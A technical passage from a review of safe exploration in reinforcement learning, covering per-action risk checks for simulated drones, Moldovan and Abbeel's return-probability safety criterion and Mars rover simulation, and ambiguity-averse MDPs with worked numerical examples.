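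Simulating more flights reduces the problem and takes only more computing time. If the check still allowed no crashes but used 14 flights, an action with a 20% risk would pass less than 5% of the time. It would also reject an action with a 5% risk about half the time, so a check with more flights works better if it allows some crashes. With 1,000 flights, the standard error at a risk of 20% is only 1.3 percentage points. But more flights only bring the estimate closer to the risk in the model. In the 2011 model, moves never fail, so the estimated risk would have been zero with either one simulated flight or a million.

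### A limit per action

Geramifard and colleagues point out that the adaptive system's crash rate of about 20% matches the limit they had set. But the limit applies to one action followed by the planner's policy, while the crash rate applies to a whole mission in which the learner may choose again at every step.

Suppose a drone flies past a danger zone for ten moves. Each move has a 19% chance of ending in a crash, and after any move the planner could steer the drone away without further risk. Every action's risk is then below the 20% limit, but the chance of a crash over the ten moves is $1-0.81^{10}$, or 88%. Keeping the total at 20% would require a limit of about 2.2% per move. Confirming with 95% confidence that an action meets this lower limit takes 135 simulated flights without a crash.

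A guarantee for the whole mission would therefore need a much stricter limit per action or a check of the complete policy, including the planner's fallback actions. It would also need an upper confidence limit for the noise in place of the mean. Using the upper limit would raise the computed risk only modestly here. If 50 out of 1,000 moves have failed, the estimate is 5% and the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 6.3%. For the drone five moves from base with one spare unit of fuel, this raises the computed risk from 3.3% to 5.0%. The program estimates only one number, so its estimation uncertainty soon becomes small, provided that this number describes the noise everywhere.

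### One noise level for the whole map

Geramifard and colleagues describe a case where the check rejects a safe route. In a modified grid world, the wind blows only in certain cells, and the passage by the danger zone is calm. The program's model still uses a single noise level for the whole map, so disturbances in the windy cells raise the noise estimate everywhere. The check then rejects the route through the calm passage, and the drone can end up with a worse policy than necessary.

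The model can also underestimate the risk. Suppose wind disturbs 40% of the moves next to the danger zone and none elsewhere, and the drone makes one move in 20 next to the zone. The pooled estimate of the disturbance rate then settles at 2%. If a quarter of the disturbances there push the drone into the zone, three moves along its edge have a true crash probability of $1-0.9^3$, or 27%. The probability under the model is 1.5%, and the check with five simulated flights approves the route 93% of the time.

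More data does not correct this underestimate. After 10,000 moves, a 95% confidence interval around the pooled estimate would run from about 1.7% to 2.3%, far below the relevant 40%. A check based on the upper end of that interval would still approve the route. A drone that avoids the danger zone makes the estimate worse, because it collects nearly all its data in calm air. A confidence set can support a guarantee only if the family of models it comes from includes the true one. Joseph, Geramifard and colleagues (2013) explain in *Reinforcement learning with misspecified model classes* that the family may not include the true model, commonly because designers know too little about the system or want to keep the model small.

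The obvious remedy is to estimate the noise separately for each part of the map, but this leaves less data for each estimate, so the error bars matter again. It also makes overestimates harder to correct. When the check rejects an action, the drone doesn't carry it out and gets no new data about it, so an estimate that is too high stays too high. Geramifard and colleagues noted in 2011 that a poor model can block learning in this way wherever it overestimates the risk. If the estimate is too low, the drone tries the action and the results can correct the estimate, though the drone may crash along the way. With one pooled noise level, data from moves elsewhere can still bring an overestimate down, which is an advantage of the 2012 model when the noise is uniform.

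The group proposed two remedies for cases where the model has the wrong form, but tested neither. One is to evaluate the learner's policy using rewards recorded on earlier flights instead of simulation. Such estimates vary widely when there are few records, so the group would use the inaccurate model to reduce their variance, with a technique called control variates. If $x$ is a recorded reward, $y$ is a related quantity from the model and $B$ is the known mean of $y$, then $x-\alpha(y-B)$ has the same mean as $x$ and, with a suitable $\alpha$, varies less. The model need not be accurate, but the technique does require some recorded experience relevant to the learner's policy, which is scarce for actions that the check has always rejected.

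The other proposal is to stop checking actions in a state once that state is well enough known. Geramifard and colleagues conjecture that the system would then converge to the optimal policy under certain conditions. Their argument relies on the learner trying every action in every state infinitely often, including actions that destroy the drone. The program measures how well known a state is by how often it has followed the planner's suggestion there. Enough experience with the suggested action could therefore end the checks on other actions, even ones the drone has never tried.

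## The 2012 counterexample and the simulated Mars rover

In 2012, Moldovan and Abbeel objected that the turbine method and the drone planner did not account for the uncertainty in their estimates, and so could not provably guarantee safety. They supported the objection with a small counterexample, a way to calculate how much margin the uncertainty requires, and a simulated Mars rover. The counterexample applies even to a planner that starts with a complete and correct belief about the transition probabilities, because the error appears only when the planner replaces that belief with its mean.

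### Safety as the ability to get home

For the turbine, damage meant a reward below a threshold, and for the drones it meant a forbidden state. Moldovan and Abbeel define safety by whether the agent can still return. A rover that cannot climb out of a crater may still work perfectly, but it can't explore anywhere else.

The agent starts in a home state $s_0$ and follows an exploration policy $\pi_o$. At a random time $T$ it receives a recall, perhaps because fuel is running low, and switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. Suppose the transition probabilities are $P$. Write $d_P(s)$ for the probability that the recall finds the agent in state $s$, and $h_P(s)$ for the probability that the return policy gets it home from there. The exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy for which

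$$E_{P\sim\beta}\Big[\sum_{s}d_P(s)\,h_P(s)\Big]\ge\delta$$

The sum is the agent's overall chance of getting home if $P$ is the true model. The formula computes this chance separately for each possible model, and then the expectation $E_{P\sim\beta}$ averages the results over the belief $\beta$.

Here $\delta$ is a probability of success, so a safety level of 0.98 corresponds to a risk limit of 2%. In the earlier confidence statements, $\delta$ was the chance that the data were misleading. A safety level of exactly 1 would rule out almost everything, because a helicopter always has some small chance of crashing. The recall comes at each step with probability $1-\gamma$, or after about 100 steps on average if $\gamma$ is 0.99.

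Moldovan and Abbeel prove that finding policies that meet this condition is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. They prove this by encoding a logical puzzle as an MDP. The puzzle is a list of clauses with three options each, and solving it means deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes at least one option true in every clause. In the MDP, the way home passes through one option per clause, and a step succeeds only if the option is true. Under the belief, all assignments are equally likely. A return policy therefore has some chance of success only if it picks options that can all be true together, so judging whether the agent can get home amounts to solving the puzzle.

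The theorem states that it is hard to decide whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists. But in the MDP used in the proof, the agent can stay at home, which is trivially safe. The proof therefore shows that it is hard to decide whether a given exploration policy is safe, which is just as much of a problem for a planner.

The problem is intractable because the transition probabilities are uncertain. In a 2011 workshop version of the paper, Moldovan and Abbeel show that once those probabilities are known, the problem becomes a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation that computers solve quickly. This gives engineers a respectable reason to plug in an estimate.

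### Three simpler definitions that fail

Moldovan and Abbeel then test three definitions of safety that look simpler than theirs, and give a small MDP against each.

Labelling certain states and actions as unsafe and forbidding them does not work in the counterexample MDP, because the risk depends on how often the agent does something as well as on what it does. A policy that takes action $a$ and then keeps alternating between harmless moves is safe at level 0.8. Another policy takes the same first action into the same state and then repeats action $c$ forever. Each use of $c$ has a 10% chance of ending in a trap, so the chance of being trapped is 65% after ten uses and approaches certainty with more. The first action and the state it leads to cannot be labelled either safe or unsafe, since both policies use them.

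A weaker condition would require only that some way back exist in every plausible model. The counterexample to this condition has two equally likely models. From a state $B$, the way home leads through an upper state in one model and through a lower state in the other. A way home certainly exists, but the agent doesn't know which one it is, so if a wrong turn is final, it gets home half the time. The formula for $\delta$-safety excludes this case because it requires a single return policy to be used in all the models.

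The last candidate is the plug-in check, with the mean of the belief as its point estimate:

$$\sum_{s}d_p(s)\,h_p(s)\ge\delta$$

Replacing the random $P$ with its mean $p$ removes the average over the belief. The counterexample has three states, two equally likely models and an agent that always repeats the same action. This policy is unsafe under the belief but safe in the average model. Where the two models differ, the average model replaces the transition with a new coin toss on each visit, whereas in reality one of the two models holds throughout.

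### The ledge: an illustration with two states

The error is easy to calculate in a simplified two-state version, which is not Moldovan and Abbeel's own example. A rover has driven off a ledge and is at the bottom, and its home is at the top. There is a 0.8 probability that the ledge is low enough to climb, in which case every attempt succeeds, and a 0.2 probability that it is too high, in which case every attempt fails and the rover stays at the bottom.

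The rover gets home with probability 0.8. In the average model, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 whatever happened before, so the rover only has to keep trying:

| Attempts | Return probability, average model | Return probability under the belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 80% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% |

With a risk limit of 2%, the drive off the ledge passes the plug-in check if the rover has time for three attempts, even though the true risk is 20%.

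The two columns agree for a single attempt but differ from the second attempt on, because a failed first attempt proves that the ledge is too high, and the average model cannot account for that. The bettor with the mystery coin had the same problem, with the right odds for one flip but the wrong odds for ten.

The same problem arises when the estimate comes from counts instead of a belief. If a rover has tried 100 different ledges once each and climbed 80 of them, the estimate is 80/100. That estimate fits a world where 80% of ledges can be climbed and the rest can't equally as well as one where every attempt on any ledge has a 20% chance of failing. A fifth of the rovers would be stranded in the first world, but none in the second, because a rover that fails there can try again until it succeeds.

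Neither of the criticised methods makes exactly this mistake. The turbine method does not average over models in its safety function, and in the drones' simulated missions each move succeeds or fails independently of the others. The counterexample shows that a best estimate is not always sufficient. It would apply to the drones if the uncertainty were about something that stays the same between moves, such as whether a motor is defective.

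The average model can also be too pessimistic. In the plank example, with 20 clean crossings and Laplace's formula, the average model has a fall probability of 1/22, so ten more crossings all succeed with probability $(21/22)^{10}$, or 63%. Averaging over the belief instead gives 21/31, or 68%. This is higher because if the first crossings go well, the plank is probably a good one, which makes the later crossings safer too. So the average model is too pessimistic when every attempt has to succeed and too optimistic when one success out of many is enough, as when a rover can keep trying to get out of a crater.

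### The exact correction

Moldovan and Abbeel's remedy keeps the average model, which is easy to plan with, and changes the rewards until the answer comes out right. Let $V_{s'}$ be the value of continuing from the next state $s'$ in a particular model, which for the return problem is the probability of getting home from there. The planner wants the average of $P_{s,a,s'}V_{s'}$ over the belief. Writing $P$ as $p+(P-p)$ splits it in two:

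$$E_\beta\Big[\sum_{s'}P_{s,a,s'}V_{s'}\Big]=\sum_{s'}p_{s,a,s'}\,E_\beta[V_{s'}]+\sum_{s'}E_\beta\big[(P_{s,a,s'}-p_{s,a,s'})\,V_{s'}\big]$$

The first sum is the ordinary calculation in the average model. Moldovan and Abbeel write the second sum, which the average model leaves out, as $\sigma^{\beta,\pi}_{s,a}$ and add it to the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. They state in Lemma 3 that with these corrected rewards, the average model gives exactly the same total as the belief, for any policy and any starting state.

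The ledge confirms it. The value of being at the top is 1 in both models, so the term for the top is the average of $P-p$, which is zero. The value of still being at the foot depends on the model:

- If the ledge is climbable (probability 0.8), the chance of remaining at the foot is 0 where the average model has 0.2, and the value of being there is 1. The contribution is $0.8\times(-0.2)\times1=-0.16$.
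- If the ledge is too high (probability 0.2), the value of being at the foot is 0, and the contribution is 0.

The correction for each attempt is therefore −0.16. In the average model, the rover makes an expected $1/0.8=1.25$ attempts, so the expected total correction is −0.2, and $1-0.2=0.8$.

The correction is negative here because the rover is likely to stay at the foot in the model where staying there is hopeless. For the ten plank crossings, the correction is positive and raises the figure from 63% to 68%.

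The problem is still hard with the lemma, because finding the correction requires the values $V_{s'}$ in every possible model, which are what the planner is meant to calculate. These values also change with the policy. In 2011, Moldovan and Abbeel tried to get round this by starting from some policy, computing its corrections, finding the best policy for those corrections, and repeating. They report that this sometimes worked but could also keep switching among policies that might be arbitrarily bad. Limiting the size of each change makes the procedure settle eventually, but only on a locally optimal policy.

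### A penalty that a planner can compute

The method of 2012 gives up exactness and puts the worst possible value in place of the unknown one. The probability of getting home lies between 0 and 1 in every model. Where $P-p$ is negative, the product $(P-p)V$ is lowest if $V$ is 1, and where $P-p$ is positive, it is lowest if $V$ is 0. The correction can therefore never be lower than

$$\sigma^{\beta}_{s,a}=\sum_{s'}E_\beta\left[\min(0,\;P_{s,a,s'}-p_{s,a,s'})\right]$$

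which depends only on the belief. According to Theorem 2, the average model with this penalty gives a lower bound on the true value for every policy. (The version in Moldovan and Abbeel's conference proceedings prints "max" instead of "min" in the theorem. That would turn the penalty into a bonus and give the rover at the ledge a return probability of 1.4. The algorithm in the same paper has "min".)

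The penalty measures how far the true probability is likely to lie from its mean. For a step that either always works or never does, the penalty is $-2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the chance that it always works. This gives −0.5 when $q = 0.5$, −0.32 for the ledge and about −0.02 when $q = 0.99$. A step known to succeed exactly 80% of the time gets no penalty, because $P$ then equals $p$. The penalty covers only uncertainty in the estimate, since the calculation already accounts for the ordinary chance of failure.

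A plug-in check with a 5% limit approved both the plank and the second bridge, which had 90 falls in 2,000 crossings, because both had a mean fall probability of 1/22. The penalty adds about 3.3 percentage points for the plank and 0.4 for the bridge, giving penalised risks of 7.8% and 4.9%. With the penalty, the check rejects the plank and still approves the bridge.

For the ledge, each attempt costs 0.32, and 1.25 attempts cost 0.4. The bound on the return probability is 0.6, while the truth is 0.8, so the method puts the risk of being stranded at 40% instead of 20%. The excess comes from the term for the top of the ledge. Being home is worth 1 in every model, but the bound allows for the possibility that it is worth nothing in the model where the climb works. In general, if the chance that a single ledge is climbable is $q$, the bound is $2q-1$:

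| Chance that the ledge is climbable | Average model | Truth under the belief | Penalised bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| 80% | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| 1% | 100% | 1% | below 0 |

The average model gives the same answer in all four rows.

The bound can be much looser if there are several ways out. Suppose the rover has two ledges, each independently climbable with probability 0.8, and its return policy picks one at random for each attempt. It gets stuck only if both are too high, which has probability 4%. The penalty is calculated separately for each transition and doesn't account for the chance to try the other ledge, so the bound remains 0.6 and overstates the risk by a factor of ten.

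With the penalty in place, planning takes two steps:

1. Find the return policy that does best in the average model with penalties. This gives every state $s$ a lower bound $v_s$ on the probability of getting home from there.
2. Find the exploration policy that learns the most, subject to

$$E^{\gamma p}_{s_0,\pi_o}\sum_{t}\left((1-\gamma)\,v_{S_t}+\gamma\,\sigma^{\beta}_{S_t,A_t}\right)\ge\delta$$

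The expectation is over runs of $\pi_o$ from $s_0$ in the average model until the recall, and $S_t$ and $A_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. The factor $1-\gamma$ is the chance that the recall comes at a given step, and the $\sigma$ term penalises uncertain transitions before the recall. Both steps are ordinary optimisation problems of moderate size. The agent takes one action, updates its belief with what it sees, and plans again. "Learning the most" means collecting an exploration bonus, as in R-max, an older algorithm that rewards the agent for trying unfamiliar transitions. The best policy under the constraint often chooses at random among several actions, which in practice led to aimless wandering, so Moldovan and Abbeel have the agent take the safest of those actions.

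### Small grid worlds

The first experiments use grids in which each square has a height from 1 to 5, with all five heights equally likely beforehand. The agent can drop to a neighbouring square from any height but climb only one level at a time. If it tries to climb higher, it stays where it is. It sees the exact heights of the squares next to it. Every deep drop is thus a ledge of the kind described above, with a fixed height that is unknown at first.

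On one map, an R-max explorer without a safety constraint gets stuck before it has seen everything, but the constrained explorer uncovers the whole map. On another, the constrained explorer at first rejects a move because it knows of no way back, then makes the move after exploring elsewhere and finding one. The unconstrained explorer makes two moves there that happen to be harmless and is trapped by the third.

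Another map shows the size of the penalty. Moving east is safe with probability 0.8, because only one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would block the return. The agent stays away at a safety level of 1.0 and goes east only when the level is 0.6 or lower, which matches the formula $2q-1$ with $q = 0.8$. An operator who would accept a 20% risk therefore has to set the risk limit at 40% to get the move approved.

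Moldovan and Abbeel also ran the explorers on randomly generated grids from 10 by 10 to 40 by 40 squares. The safety constraint increased the share of the map that the agent uncovered, because the unconstrained explorers kept getting stuck. A safety rule normally reduces exploration, as it did in the second turbine experiment, but it increases exploration in a world full of traps.

### The rover on Mars

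In the larger experiment, Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. They took the heights from terrain models built from images by HiRISE, a camera orbiting the planet. The models have one point per metre and are accurate to about 25 cm. Moldovan and Abbeel divided the area into 5,000 squares of 20 by 20 metres and gave the planner a belief in which the squares' heights were independent and normally distributed. The rover could measure heights from a distance, with an error that grew from about 2 cm at 20 metres to 10 cm at 100 metres.

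The simulated rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but up slopes of up to only 5 degrees. It could therefore descend up to 20 metres from one square to the next but climb only 1.75 metres, so any crater could trap it. Signals from Earth take many minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there cannot rely on immediate guidance.

Each run lasted 15,000 steps and was scored by how much it reduced entropy, a measure of the rover's uncertainty about the heights. A larger reduction means the rover learned more of the map.

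| Constraint | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety level 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 ± 1.47 |
| Safety level 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 ± 7.14 |
| Safety level 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 ± 3.19 |
| Average model at 0.98 | as poor as with no constraint | 2.55 ± 0.42 |
| None | 3,214 | 1.62 ± 0.26 |

Without a constraint, the rover quickly got stuck in a crater. It learned 2.4 times as much at the strictest level and about 11 times as much at 0.70. A level of 1.0 was impossible because a normally distributed height always leaves some chance that the way back is blocked.

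The fourth row matters most for plug-in checks. The rover had a complete belief about the terrain and a nominal risk limit of 2%, but the check did not help. This is probably because a failed climb leaves the rover in place, and the return calculation in the average model sets no limit on the number of attempts. The calculation therefore treats a crater wall with a 1% chance of being climbable as a reliable exit that takes about 100 tries. A stricter limit would have made little difference, since the computed risk of entering such a crater is close to zero. The limit works only where the heights are already known so well that there is almost no uncertainty for the average to hide.

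The planning times are worse than Moldovan and Abbeel suggest when they describe the algorithm as almost as efficient as planning in a known MDP. A step with the safety constraint took roughly three to seven times as long as one without it. At 5.86 seconds per step, the whole run needs about 24 hours of computing, which is probably acceptable for a slow rover but is too long for a helicopter.

The experiment gives stronger evidence that the constraint matters than of how safe it is. Moldovan and Abbeel report one entropy figure per safety level, from one stretch of terrain, and don't indicate how much it would vary. They also don't report how often a constrained rover ends up unable to return, so readers can't compare that rate with the 2% limit. The experiment didn't use a physical robot. Moldovan's doctoral thesis at Berkeley, *Safety, Risk Awareness and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*,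 has a chapter on safe exploration, and its abstract describes the experiments as synthetic.

### What the guarantee depends on

Theorem 2 gives a provable guarantee. Moldovan and Abbeel's safety level combines the risk limit and the chance of misleading data in one probability of getting home, averaged over everything the agent considers possible, whereas a guarantee based on a confidence set states the two separately. A single probability is convenient, but how reliable the guarantee is depends on how accurate the agent's belief is.

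The Mars belief treats errors in neighbouring heights as independent. Suppose a crater has three exits, each with a 20% chance of being too steep. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are too steep is 0.8%. If the orbital images had smoothed the whole crater wall in the same way, all three estimates would be wrong together, and the chance would be closer to 20%. Moldovan and Abbeel's theory allows for correlated beliefs, and they count this among the paper's main contributions. Their Mars experiment does not use correlated heights, although moves into and out of the same square share one unknown height. The 5-degree slope limit is also an assumption. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, which simulates a rover at the same coordinates and cites the same engineering guide, lets it climb 30 degrees.

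Because $\delta$-safety averages over the belief, a plan that fails 2% of the time under every model meets a level of 0.98, and so does a plan that is certain to fail under one model with a 2% chance of being true but perfectly safe under every other model. The definition is therefore not ambiguity-averse, although the computable version does penalize doubtful transitions. *Risk-aware Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Cautious Exploration* also keeps a belief over the transition probabilities and updates it during exploration, but approximates the moments of the resulting belief about the risk. A second moment shows how widely the risk varies from model to model, which the mean alone does not show.

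The printed algorithm also weakens the guarantee of return. It resets the home state to the agent's current position each time it plans, so the constraint protects the way back to that position, not to the original starting point. At a level of 1.0 this is harmless, since a chain of certain returns leads all the way back. At 0.98 the risks can compound. If each of 100 moves carried the full 2% risk allowed and the risks were independent, the chance of a complete return would be $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%.

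Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) warn in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* that under any guarantee of this type, which promises safety only with high probability at each step, a long enough run is certain to include a dangerous action. For the rover on a finite map, this is the worst case rather than the likely one, because most of its moves cross ground it has already measured, where the remaining risk is tiny. The doubtful moves run out once the rover knows the map, but the constraint does not limit how many it makes before then.

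### Later replies

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* objects mainly to solving a large linear program at every step, which it calls demanding even for small state spaces. Its own algorithm takes the transitions as known and deterministic. It uses regression to decide which squares are safe to enter, then separately searches for routes out and back that stay on safe squares, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel combine the two questions. This allowed one-metre squares instead of 20-metre ones over an area of 120 by 70 metres, and the simulated rover explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach. The comparison did not include Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm, so it is not evidence about which algorithm explores better.

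The theorem in that paper covers the entire run, but the experiment did not use the settings the theorem requires. A guarantee for the entire run makes the rover very cautious, because every step beyond familiar ground uses up part of the permitted failure probability. The experiment therefore used a fixed, narrower error margin intended to keep each iteration safe, and the paper notes that Moldovan and Abbeel had made the same choice. Both simulations went without a guarantee for the entire run so that the rover could explore a useful amount of terrain.

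Roderick and colleagues aim to guarantee safety throughout the run when transitions are random and unknown. They describe the 2012 method as the only earlier one they know of for such environments, but object that its agent already knows a function that turns observable features into transition probabilities. For the rover, this function specifies which height differences it can climb, so the uncertainty is only about the heights.

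Their alternative relies on analogies. A tightrope walker can practise on a rope close to the ground and apply what she learns to a high one, if the two ropes behave alike. Similarly, their agent tries actions where mistakes are harmless and transfers the estimated probabilities to similar actions elsewhere. It must be given a limit on how much the transition probabilities of two similar actions can differ. With probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is again a permitted error, it never takes a dangerous action, however long the training lasts.

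Their definition of safety uses a set of permitted states and actions, which Moldovan and Abbeel's first counterexample seems to rule out. The definition works because the agent must be certain of being able to return after any action in the set, so repeating an action adds no risk. But this forbids any step like the one at the start of that counterexample, which carries some risk even when taken once. The approach also needs a starting set of safe actions, advance knowledge of which actions are immediately dangerous, and a trustworthy measure of similarity. If the practice rope is slacker than the high one, the estimate can be wrong in a way that practice cannot reveal.

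## Planning that keeps the uncertainty: ambiguity-averse decision processes

Moldovan and Abbeel judged a plan by its chance of getting home, averaged over every model the agent considers possible. A more cautious planner might consider only the worst of those models, or the worst few. In 2026, Benyamine and colleagues put these criteria into a single framework, ambiguity-averse MDPs, and worked out which criteria the usual planning algorithms can handle.

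### One score from many models

The framework treats the transition probabilities $P$ as random, with belief $\beta$. For a policy $\pi$ and one particular $P$, let $V^\pi_P$ be the expected discounted reward if $P$ is the true model. Since nobody knows $P$, this value is itself a random quantity. A risk measure $\mathcal R$, which is a rule for turning a random quantity into a single number, then gives the policy its score:

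$$\text{score}(\pi)=\mathcal R\big(V^\pi_P\big),\qquad P\sim\beta$$

The calculation of $V^\pi_P$ already takes account of chance in the outcomes, so $\mathcal R$ deals only with doubt about the model. Several older methods differ only in what they put in for $\beta$ and $\mathcal R$:

| Method | Belief | Risk measure |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | all on one model | any of those below, with the same result |
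| Multi-model MDP | spread over models | mean |
| Percentile optimisation | spread over models | a low percentile of the value |
| Robust MDP | only the set of possible models matters | lowest value |
| Optimistic MDP | only the set of possible models matters | highest value |

Robust MDPs go back to 2005 papers by Nilim and El Ghaoui and by Iyengar. The planner picks a set of plausible models and looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value across that set. Delage and Mannor's percentile optimisation (2010) is less strict. At the 5% level, it scores a policy by the value that the policy reaches or exceeds in models with a combined probability of 95% under the planner's beliefs.

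The first row describes the plug-in check, which puts all the belief on one model. $V^\pi_P$ is then a constant, so its mean, percentiles and minimum are equal. A cautious risk measure therefore has no effect once a planner has reduced its belief to a point estimate.

The name "ambiguity-averse MDP" is a little misleading, since the framework also covers the mean, which is neutral toward model uncertainty, and the highest value, which is optimistic.

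### Fixed probabilities and redrawn ones

Benyamine and colleagues distinguish two meanings of a random $P$. In the static case, the probabilities are fixed before the first step and stay the same, although nobody knows them. In the resampled case, a new, independent draw from the same distribution replaces them at every step. A bridge of unknown strength fits the static case, while a ford whose current changes unpredictably between crossings roughly fits the resampled case.

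Their example has two states. At each step a machine stays in the first state with probability $x$ and otherwise leaves it for good, and $x$ could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal plausibility. The machine earns a reward of 1 for every step that it starts in the first state. Suppose this state is hazardous and the "reward" counts time spent there, so that less is better. The paper uses a discount of 1/2, but 0.9 shows the differences more clearly. It has the same effect as a 10% chance, after each step, that the mission ends. For a known $x$, the expected time in the hazard is

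$$1+0.9x+(0.9x)^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-0.9x}$$

The average model has $x=1/2$, which gives $1/0.55$, or 1.82 steps. If $x$ is fixed but unknown, the true average is the mean of this expression over all values of $x$:

$$\int_0^1\frac{dx}{1-0.9x}=\frac{-\ln 0.1}{0.9}\approx 2.56$$

The worst case, $x=1$, gives 10. If $x$ is instead redrawn at every step, the chance that the machine is still in the hazard after $t$ steps is the product of $t$ independent draws. The mean of that product is $(1/2)^t$, so the expected time is again 1.82.

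A plug-in check with a limit of 2 steps would approve this plan because it computes an average of 1.82 steps in the hazard. If $x$ is fixed, the true average is 28% above the limit. The 1.82 is also the median over the possible models, so in half of them the machine spends longer than that in the hazard.

If $x$ is fixed, staying in the hazard for one step is evidence about the model, as the rover's failed climb at the ledge was. The mean of the belief about $x$ rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the expected remaining time in the hazard rises from 2.56 to 3.46. If $x$ changes at every step, staying once is not evidence about the next step, and the expected remaining time is still 1.82.

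So the plug-in check with an average model gives the right average risk when nature redraws the transition probabilities independently at every step. But more data can reduce estimation uncertainty only if what is being estimated stays the same. When a planner has to account for errors in its estimates, the true probabilities are therefore nearly always fixed.

### Which way the error runs

The average model underestimates this hazard, whereas it slightly overestimated the risk of crossing the earlier plank ten times. Such overestimates can be much larger. Suppose a robot has to cross another plank ten times, and the plank is equally likely to be sound or poor. The robot survives each crossing with probability 1 if the plank is sound and 0.8 if it is poor. The average model uses a survival probability of 0.9 per crossing, so it gives $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, for all ten. The true probability is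 $(1+0.8^{10})/2$, or 55%.

Both errors occur because the functions $x^{10}$ and $1/(1-0.9x)$ are convex, meaning their graphs bend upward. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function's value at the average. The average model therefore underestimates the time in danger in the first example and the chance of survival in the second.

The same inequality explains why the average model was too optimistic about the rover's repeated attempts to climb the ledge. A mission may well include both kinds of risk, and then only a full calculation shows whether the average model is too optimistic or too pessimistic.

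There is no error if the plan uses each uncertain probability at most once and the uncertainties are independent. If the robot crosses ten different planks, each independently sound or poor, 35% is correct. But if the ten planks come from one batch and are either all sound or all poor, the answer is 55% again, even though the robot never crosses the same plank twice.

The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reproduces a formula by Mannor and colleagues that estimates the gap from the data. For the two-state example, it reduces to the squared discount times the variance of $x$ times the cube of the average model's value. That comes to $0.81\times\frac{1}{12}\times 6.01$, or 0.41, which raises the estimate from 1.82 to 2.22, just over half of the correction needed. The formula leaves out higher-order terms, which are large when the belief is as wide as this one and shrink quickly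 as data come in. If the machine has stayed in 500 of 1,000 observed steps, the whole gap is about 0.001.

### Three standards

A safety check can hold a plan to any of three standards. For the ten crossings they give very different risks:

| What the check computes | Risk of a fall |
|---|---|
| Risk in the average model | 65% |
| Risk averaged over the models | 45% |
| Risk under the unfavourable model | 89% |

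The plug-in check computes the risk in the average model. The 2012 return criterion averages the risk over the models, which is correct for an agent that trusts its belief and is indifferent to the source of the risk. Only a check that uses the unfavourable models is ambiguity-averse. In this example the plug-in check happens to be stricter than the average over models because of the convexity, not because of any caution, and for the machine in the hazard it is more lenient.

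Bäuerle and Rieder (2019), in *Markov Decision Processes Under Ambiguity*, introduce ambiguity aversion with an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg suggested. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Offered 100 euros for drawing a black ball, most people choose the first urn. Anyone who treats the two colours alike when judging the second urn gives both bets a 50% chance of winning, so neither using the average model nor averaging over models justifies this preference. The preference makes sense for someone who takes into account that the second urn may contain very few black balls.

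For planning, Bäuerle and Rieder propose a measure that runs from neutrality to the worst case. If $C_P$ is the expected cost of a policy in model $P$, they minimise

$$\frac1\theta\ln E_{P\sim\beta}\left[e^{\theta C_P}\right]$$

For a small positive $\theta$, the score is approximately the average cost plus $\theta/2$ times the variance of the cost over the models. As $\theta$ grows, the score approaches the worst-case cost. With $\theta=2$ and the probability of a fall as the cost, the ten crossings score 0.62, while their average risk is 0.45. The same score comes from raising the probability of a poor plank from 50% to 86%, averaging the risk with that new probability, and subtracting a penalty for departing from the original belief.

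Under some continuity and compactness conditions, the best policy for an ambiguity-averse planner is provably also the best policy for a neutral planner that starts from a more pessimistic belief. An engineer could therefore build caution into the belief and average over it as usual. But the right pessimistic belief depends on the costs, so nobody can write it down before solving the problem.

### Which risk measures allow dynamic programming

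Most planners rely on dynamic programming, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. The average over fixed models does not follow this pattern. In the two-state example, using 2.56 as the value of remaining in the hazard gives a current value of $1+0.9\times\frac12\times2.56$, or 2.15, instead of 2.56. The correct entry is 3.46, the expected time for a machine that has already stayed once, because staying provides evidence about $x$ even though the state is the same.

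Benyamine and colleagues asked which risk measures avoid this problem. Their theorems cover MDPs with finitely many states and actions and a discount below 1, in which the doubts about different states are independent and the set of possible models is convex, so that any mixture of two possible models is also possible. They require the dynamic programming equations to hold for every MDP of this kind. The risk measure must not be constant and must depend only on the probability distribution of the value. In the first theorem it must also be monotone, which means that a value at least as high in every model cannot get a lower score. The result is a short list:

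- For fixed probabilities, only the lowest value and the highest value work.
- For redrawn probabilities, the lowest value, the highest value and the mean work.

A second theorem assumes a form of continuity instead of monotonicity, so that small shifts in the distribution of values change the score only slightly. Under this assumption, no score works when the transition probabilities are fixed, and only the mean works when they are redrawn.

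The second theorem holds because dynamic programming requires the score to be additive for independent quantities and to double when the quantity doubles. The score of a random value must then equal the score of the average of $n$ independent copies of it. This average converges to the mean as $n$ grows, so a continuous score must be the mean. The argument doesn't apply to the lowest value, which isn't continuous in this sense because a terrible model with a one-in-a-million probability lowers the minimum as much as one that is nearly certain.

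This rules out percentiles and the average over the worst 5% of models, known in finance as conditional value at risk. When the equations do hold, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, as in ordinary planning, and repeated updating finds it. At a discount of 0.9, each round of updates removes at least a tenth of the remaining error in the values.

This result concerns equations that refer to states alone. Benyamine and colleagues point out that a planner may be able to recover similar equations by adding a variable to the state, such as the reward collected so far, or may instead improve a policy by gradient steps, without such equations. They leave open how well either approach would work.

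### What is hard to compute

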